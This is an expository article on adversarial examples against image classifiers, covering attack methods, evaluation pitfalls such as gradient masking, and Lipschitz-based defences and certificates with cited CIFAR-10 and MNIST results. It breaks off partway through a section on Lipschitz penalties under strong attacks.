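# Lipschitz regularisation and feature denoising as defences against adversarial examples, alone and with adversarial training

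## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence tested?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a small limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns images. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after changes too faint for a person to notice. Two of the many proposed defences alter the network itself. Lipschitz regularisation adds a training penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Feature denoising adds layers, called denoising blocks, that filter the network's internal activations. Both are usually compared with adversarial training, which keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the network on adversarial examples.

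An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one score per class through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where some pattern occurs in the image. The last layer turns the final feature maps into class scores, called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If "cat" is correct and scores 7 while "dog" comes next with 5, the margin is 2. An attacker succeeds by pushing the margin below zero.

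Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added so much noise that the digits were hard to read, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

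*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε of about 0.03, the score rises by nearly 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

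### Budgets and norms

Write $g_k(z)$ for the score that the network gives to class k on input z. For an image x with correct class y, an adversarial example is any z such that

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The last condition keeps z a valid image, with d pixel values between 0 and 1. The middle condition is the perturbation budget, which depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

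Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of defended models. The leaderboard sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most eight levels up or down. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

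Results in the two norms are easy to confuse, so the conversion is worth working through. An attacker who uses the full ℓ∞ budget on every number of a CIFAR-10 image makes an ℓ2 change of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74 .$$

A common ℓ2 test radius is 108/255, or about 0.42, so the ℓ∞ budget allows changes roughly four times as long. Within this ℓ2 radius, an attacker who changed every number equally could move each by only about two levels. But neither budget contains the other, since an ℓ2 attacker may also move a single number by 108 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

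In practice, ℓ∞ at 8/255 is a harder test than ℓ2 at 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's 98 models built for ℓ∞ at 8/255 averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack, while its 20 models built for ℓ2 at 0.5 averaged 76.36%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is large.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Searching for an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where θ stands for the network's weights, that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image shows which way to nudge each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε along the sign of that gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones.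 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and sgn replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping every number to within ε of its original value. For ℓ2, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times.

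Adversarial training puts this search inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th of N training images and $y_i$ is its correct class. The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss on that image. The outer minimum is training, which seeks weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the training images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so each training step uses PGD to approximate it and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

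Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with seven-step PGD at 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained ordinarily. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network's weights were the same in all three tests, so the drop in accuracy was due to the stronger attacks.

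All three were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model, including any defence built into it, and can use its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the weights, but can query the model and work from its scores or labels, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Transfer is often weak, so a defence tested only on transferred examples has had an easy test. When Mądry and colleagues built their examples on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. Examples from a copy trained only on clean images did almost no damage, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

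Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong class, while any wrong class counts as success for an untargeted attack. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are easier to resist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, nevertheless used targeted attacks on ImageNet, arguing that mistaking one breed of dog for another is hardly a meaningful failure. ImageNet results therefore need to be reported with the attack's goal.

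### Upper and lower bounds

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it instead.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried. Each successful attack produces an adversarial example that can be checked, but a better attack might succeed where these failed, so the empirical figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget. Some inputs without a proof may also be safe, so the certified figure is a lower bound, and often a loose one.

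Accuracy under attack is sometimes close to the accuracy that has been proven. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network trained with certification in mind. Its developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks lowered that to 93.96%, and the proven accuracy was 93.32%. The true value is therefore within a range of 0.64 percentage points, and the figure first reported was above that range.

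### When gradients mislead the attack

Empirical figures go badly wrong through gradient masking: adversarial examples exist, but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. It can arise from something as trivial as the scale of the scores. With $z_i$ for the score of class i and $p_i$ for its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

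If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0. All the coefficients then approach zero, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. Multiplying every score by a thousand causes this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found that a cross-entropy attack left one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.67% accuracy, while other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to the same kind of rounding.

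Other defences mask gradients by design. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not proved. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The same techniques apply to denoising filters. If the filter is smooth, the attacker can usually compute gradients through it. If it is not, the attacker runs the filter normally but computes gradients as though it returned its input unchanged. This works because a denoiser's output stays close to its input. For a defence with random components, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

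Signs of masking include a single-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that PGD missed. An attack allowed perturbations of any size should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If it does not, the attack is flawed and the test overstates the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures without hand-tuning. It combines four attacks:

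- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
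- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues held up well, with 44.04% accuracy. AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 93.6% on clean images.

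### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks cannot reliably test every defence. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard test is reliable for them. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences based on diffusion models, a type of image generator. Evaluators therefore also need adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to attack the whole defence end to end.

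Even adaptive attacks can overestimate a defence's robustness if they are too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Their own authors had already tested nearly all of these defences with adaptive attacks. Better adaptive attacks reduced accuracy for all thirteen, in some cases to zero and in one case from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they did report every defence they chose.

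One of the thirteen defences is especially relevant to combining defences. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and a gradient is valid only very close to the point where it is computed. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a published accuracy under attack of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image. AutoAttack had reduced it only to 18.50% in Croce and Hein's test of the same defence. Adversarial training alone gives a network of that type over 40%, so adding the component destroyed the protection that training would have provided. A likely reason is that adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses. If a component stops PGD from finding strong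 adversarial examples during training, the network trains on weak ones and remains vulnerable to strong ones.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that automates part of this work by searching over combinations of known attack techniques, though people still have to invent new ones. The program was tested on 24 defended models. On ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better.

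Because adversarial training protects a network by itself, a test of any other component has to measure that component's effect separately. A component is "used alone" when the network is trained without adversarial examples. For defences that had been combined with adversarial training, the main results of Athalye and colleagues give each defence's accuracy without adversarial training, which was between 0% and 9%. When a network has both, the fair comparison is with the same network adversarially trained without the component, using attacks adapted to each version.

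## How is a small Lipschitz constant meant to stop adversarial examples?

If a network's class scores can change only slowly, a small budget may not be enough to push the margin below zero. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast they can change. For a network g that turns an image into a vector of class scores, it is the smallest number L for which

$$\|g(x)-g(z)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-z\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, z .$$

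If L is 10 and an attacker moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, the score vector moves by at most 1, for any image and any direction. The definition has to use the scores because the predicted label jumps at the boundary between two classes, and no finite L can limit a jump. The idea of controlling this constant goes back to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, but they offered no algorithm or experiment, according to *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017).

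### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

In the earlier example, "cat" leads "dog" by 7 to 5, so the margin M is 2. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close that gap. The shortest way to reach a tie is to lower "cat" by 1 and raise "dog" by 1, which moves the score vector a distance of √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. Lowering "cat" alone would move it a distance of 2. Since the scores move at most L times as far as the image, the image has to move at least √2/L.

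The general argument is the same. Let a perturbation δ lower the correct score by a and raise a rival score by b. Both changes belong to one score vector, which moves by at most L‖δ‖₂, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². And because (a + b)² never exceeds 2(a² + b²),

$$a+b \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Every rival starts at least M behind, so none can catch up while the right-hand side is below M. No perturbation shorter than

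$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can therefore change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this and used it to certify networks. With M = 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or 0.1414. The standard ℓ2 radius for certified CIFAR-10 results is 36/255, or 0.1412, so this image just passes. With L = 20 it would fail, unless the margin doubled too.

The proof also works with any upper bound on L, though a looser bound gives a smaller radius. Given such a bound, certifying an image takes a single forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented, so gradient masking cannot inflate it. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct, so certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions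 that have a certificate.

The factor √2 is specific to ℓ2. If L instead limits the largest change in any score relative to the largest change in any pixel value, both scores can move by the full amount at once, and the radius becomes M/(2L), measured in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 certificate gives weak protection against ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker changes every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image equally, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1414 covers changes of only about two-thirds of a brightness level, compared with eight levels in the usual ℓ∞ budget.

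The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L. Dividing all the scores by ten makes L ten times smaller, but it shrinks the margin just as much, so the radius stays the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, use this to show that rescaling a trained network's scores cannot make it more robust. A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust either. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its L must be at least 100 or so. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, but that was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

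Training therefore has to enlarge margins as well as limit L. Tsuzuku and colleagues do both by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want to certify. The correct class must still score highest after this addition, so training favours a larger margin between the original scores or a smaller L. If c is far too large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same scores, which makes it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

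### Bounding the constant layer by layer

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so the methods work with an upper bound. Suppose the first layer stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most L₁, and the second stretches the distance between its own inputs by at most L₂. Two images at distance d are then at most L₁d apart after the first layer and L₂L₁d apart after the second. Repeating this through all D layers gives the product bound:

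$$L \;\le\; L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_D .$$

If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant is 1,024, but it falls to 1 if every layer has constant 1. The bound is often loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

The limits for common layers, in ℓ2, are:

| Layer | Limit on its Lipschitz constant |
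|---|---|
| Fully connected, Wx + b | the spectral norm of W |
| Convolution | the spectral norm of the full matrix that performs it |
| ReLU (sets negative values to zero) | 1 |
| Max pooling over separate windows | 1 |
| Batch normalisation, at test time | the largest scaling factor of any channel |
| Residual block, x + F(x) | 1 + the limit for F |

Subtracting a fully connected layer's outputs for two inputs x and z cancels the bias b and leaves W(x − z). W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor equal to W's largest singular value, the spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

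Convolutions are linear too, but their matrices are enormous. If a layer takes 64 feature maps of 32×32 and returns as many, its matrix has more than four billion entries. Some methods instead flatten the filters into a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and take its spectral norm. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, compared the two norms for randomly chosen filters and found them very different. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the true norm is at least the small matrix's norm and can be up to √n times as large, where n is the number of filter positions that use the same input value. For a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9 and the factor is 3. Over ten such layers, using the small matrices could understate the bound by a factor of 59,049.

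Batch normalisation can undo limits on the weights. During training, it divides each channel by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale. Halving the previous layer's weights also halves the standard deviation, so the division restores the output to its original size. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that this cancelled earlier methods' control of the weights, and they included batch normalisation layers in their bound for this reason.

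A residual block adds its input to the output of a few inner layers. A change in the input and the resulting change in the inner layers' output can point the same way, so the block's limit is 1 plus the limit of the inner layers. If the inner layers have a limit of 1, the block's limit is 2, and the product over ten blocks is again 1,024. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the product bound does not apply to them.

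### Penalising the spectral norm

There are two ways to keep the product small. Lipschitz regularisation penalises a large bound during training, but training balances this penalty against better classification, so the final bound is unknown until training ends. A Lipschitz-constrained network keeps the bound at or below a chosen value, whatever weights it learns. The bound of a regularised network, computed after training, can also be used to certify images, but it may be so large that the certificates are useless.

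Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise the spectral norm σ(W) of every weight matrix. With J for the ordinary training loss, they minimise

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i}\sigma(W_i)^2 ,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay, the most common penalty on weights, shrinks all the singular values of a matrix. This one acts only on the largest, so the layer can still pass on information in other directions. Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new images, and did not propose the penalty as a defence against attacks.

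Finding the largest singular value from scratch at every training step would be slow, so they use power iteration. It starts with a random vector v and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top W v}{\|W^\top W v\|_2}, \qquad \sigma(W) \approx \|Wv\|_2 .$$

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part with the largest singular value gradually dominates. If the two largest values are 2 and 1, five rounds increase the first part relative to the second by a factor of 1,024. If they are 2 and 1.9, the factor is only 1.7. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is usually enough if v is kept from the previous step. The penalty then adds λσuvᵀ to the gradient, where u is Wv scaled to length 1. For a convolution, Gouk and colleagues replace multiplication by W and Wᵀ with the convolution and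 its transpose, which gives the true spectral norm without building the large matrix.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate of L too small and the certified radius too large. This error matters little for a penalty, but it can invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. They also describe how a formal check of one published certification program uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

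### Fixing the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation turns the penalty into a constraint. Instead of W, the layer uses

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)} ,$$

which has a spectral norm of exactly 1 if σ(W) is exact. If every layer has this form, and the activation functions have constant 1, the product bound is 1 as well. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed the method for image generators, to stabilise the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. They stress that it sets the spectral norm to a chosen value, which the earlier penalty does not attempt.

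A looser version rescales a matrix only when its norm is too large. After every training step, Gouk and colleagues replace W by W/max(1, ‖W‖/λ), where λ is now the limit for each layer. A plain chain of D layers has a Lipschitz bound of λ^D, so even a λ of 1.2 gives a bound of about 38 over twenty layers. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) applies the same rule and reports faster training than with a fixed norm.

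Whether such a network stays within its limit depends on how its designers compute the norm. Miyato and colleagues used power iteration on flattened filters, so their convolutional layers could exceed a constant of 1. This does little harm in an image generator, but a robustness certificate requires an upper bound on the norm of the true convolution.

### Parseval networks

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues did design as a defence, push all the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1. A matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal if it is square. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The method starts from a penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix I:

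$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2 .$$

Minimising this fully after each training step would be too expensive. Parseval training takes one small step instead. After each ordinary update of the weights, it applies

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\, W W^\top W .$$

This update changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²). Values below 1 grow, values between 1 and the square root of 1 + 1/β shrink, and a value of 1 does not change. Cisse and colleagues chose β = 0.0003 for CIFAR-10, so one update moves a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982. Near 1, halving a deviation takes about 1,150 updates, while the ordinary training updates keep moving the weights in other directions. Even so, the singular values of their fully connected CIFAR-10 network clustered tightly around 1.

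Convolutions and residual sums need separate treatment. For convolutions, Parseval networks flatten the filters and correct for the repeated use of each input. If a one-dimensional filter has width 2k + 1, they make this correction by dividing the output by √(2k + 1), which keeps the layer's constant at or below 1. For residual sums, they replace x + F(x) with a weighted average αx + (1 − α)F(x), where α lies between 0 and 1. If F has constant 1, the average does too, so the bound for ten blocks is 1 instead of 1,024. The network learns α, and after each update the algorithm moves the average's two weights to the nearest non-negative values that sum to 1.

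*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) lists Parseval networks among the architectural constraints, while Brau and colleagues class them as regularisation. Regularisation is the better label because the update only brings the weight matrices close to orthogonal and the last layer has only ordinary weight decay, so the method doesn't enforce a fixed Lipschitz bound on the whole network.

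### Exactly orthogonal layers

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm caps its largest singular value, but the others can be much smaller. A signal that halves in each of ten layers ends up at about a thousandth of its original size. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation, and *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector with constrained layers, gives this as its reason for keeping all the singular values near 1. The shrinking matters for robustness because a network with L = 1 can build up large margins only if its scores change at close to the permitted rate. Anil and colleagues proved that requiring orthogonality loses little. If a network with spectral norms of at most 1 computes a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, all the singular values of its weight matrices can be set to 1 without changing the function.

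The usual approach is to train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one every time the network runs. Gradients pass through the conversion, so ordinary training still works, and after training the orthogonal matrix can often be stored. Three conversions are common:

- Björck iteration repeats the Parseval update with β = ½. Starting from a singular value of 0.5, it gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds per forward pass in training and at least 15 at the end.
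- The matrix exponential turns any skew-symmetric matrix A (one that changes sign when transposed) into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, with entries −t and t off the diagonal, it gives a rotation by the angle t.
- The Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), does the same without an infinite series, but has to invert a matrix.

Making a convolution orthogonal is harder, because orthogonal flattened filters do not make the whole operation orthogonal. One solution is to use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a small separate matrix for each frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. Another solution, skew orthogonal convolution, approximates a matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses training steps that keep the weights orthogonal throughout, so they never need to be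 converted to orthogonal form.

Residual connections can also have a constant of 1 by design. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced the convex potential layer:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\, W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b) .$$

With a single input and weight w, the layer's slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − 2w²/w² = −1 where it is on. In higher dimensions, the layer never lengthens a difference between inputs in any direction, so no averaging is necessary.

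The activation function matters too, because ReLU sets negative values to zero and so loses part of the signal. Anil and colleagues proved that if a single-output ReLU network has weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1 and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. Sorting makes the network non-linear but only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the activation vector.

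### Local control through input gradients

All the methods so far limit the network's weights and so affect every possible input. Their control is global. Input-gradient penalties are local: they flatten the loss around the training images. The technique dates from 1992, when Drucker and LeCun introduced it as "double backpropagation", and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to adversarial examples. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, minimise the average over the training images of

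$$J(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_x J(x)\|_*^2 .$$

The starred norm depends on the attack. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the ordinary length of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction raises the loss by about ε times that sum.

The gradient describes the slope of the loss at a single point, and the slope can change a short distance away, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small change in loss nearby. Suppose the loss is ReLU(1000(x − 0.01)) for a single input x. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero. At x = 0.03, which is within a budget of 8/255, the loss is 20. Networks with ReLU activations consist of many linear pieces joined at such corners. A small gradient may therefore only hide nearby high-loss inputs from PGD, as in gradient masking. The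 penalty also acts only on the training images, while a certificate has to hold for new ones.

Finlay and Oberman worked out what a guarantee would require. Let J now be a loss that is below a threshold J₀ only when the prediction is correct, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its straight-line approximation within the budget. The prediction on x is safe if

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x J(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \le J_0 - J(x) .$$

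The penalty reduces the first term directly, but ω(ε) can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling and call the result a heuristic measure of robustness.

A local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within the perturbation budget around one image, would give a valid certificate, usually with a larger radius than the global constant gives. But computing it is feasible only for small networks, and Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that an approximation would not guarantee robustness. They chose the coarser global bound because they could compute it for large networks.

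## How well do Lipschitz methods defend without adversarial training?

Lipschitz penalties used alone have given little protection on anything harder than handwritten digits, though few people have tested them with strong attacks. Networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound can be proved robust on many images, but only against small ℓ2 changes, and only if the training loss also enlarges the margin.

### Parseval networks in 2017

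Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained plain and Parseval versions of the same residual network, each with and without adversarial training. They used the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and stated its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio,

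$$20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

so a lower number means a stronger attack. At 50, the image vector is 316 times as long as the perturbation. At 33, it is about 45 times as long. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 50 | 45 | 40 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Parseval | 96.3 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
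| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 95.5 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 96.1 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 79.7 | 65.8 | 57.3 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Parseval | 80.7 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 79.2 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 80.2 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

Under the mildest attack on CIFAR-10, Parseval training alone reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, it raised the plain network's accuracy of 67.2% by only two points, while adversarial training raised it by almost 18. Cisse and colleagues concluded that Parseval training protects against very small changes to an image and that adversarial training helps against larger ones. They recommended combining the two against strong noise.

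The CIFAR-100 results only partly fit that account. The combination was the most accurate of the four networks at the three milder levels, but at the strongest its accuracy fell to 39.6%, below either method alone. A version of Parseval training that kept ordinary residual sums also gave inconsistent results. It scored 61.4% at the strongest level on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, worse than the plain network, but had the best CIFAR-100 result at that level, 52.6%, when combined with adversarial training. On SVHN, which had no adversarially trained network for comparison, full Parseval training raised accuracy at the strongest level from 88.1% to 88.5%.

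Cisse and colleagues also trained fully connected networks. Parseval training made these networks as robust as adversarial training did on CIFAR-10, and combining the two methods made them the most robust on MNIST.

All these figures come from a weak attack, one that leaves an undefended network with 67% accuracy. Even at its strongest, it changed each pixel value of a typical CIFAR-10 image by at most about three brightness levels, while the usual ℓ∞ budget allows eight. Cisse and colleagues chose this single-step attack because its adversarial examples transfer between networks, so it can stand in for an attacker who does not know the model, but it does not measure how well the network would withstand PGD.

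The test probably also made adversarial training look more effective than it was. Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with single-step adversarial examples, generated with the same kind of attack they later used to test the network. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on stronger examples, and its accuracy was still about ten percentage points lower under twenty-step PGD than under a single-step attack.

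### Penalties under stronger attacks

Few results exist for networks with only a Lipschitz penalty under strong attacks. Work from 2017 on input-gradient penalties found gains against transferred examples, which are a weak test. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* includes networks with spectral normalisation alone, mainly for comparison with adversarially trained ones. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports a more recent test, using PGD and a second white-box attack.

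Their penalty works on pairs of inputs. For each training image x, they add random noise to make a neighbour y, and they compare the features φ that the network computes just before its final layer. The penalty for one pair is

$$\max\left(0,\; \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|_2^2 - L^2\,\|x-y\|_2^2\right),$$

which is zero if the features moved at most L times as far as the image. Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032. They tried three kinds of final layer on top of the features: an ordinary linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained for a large margin), and a prototype classifier, which picks the class whose learned example image has the nearest features.

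The penalty made networks much more robust on MNIST. Under forty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, the penalised network with the prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while every unpenalised network fell to nearly zero. The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the prediction. With the ordinary linear layer, the penalty roughly doubled the size of that change, from 0.91 to 1.79.

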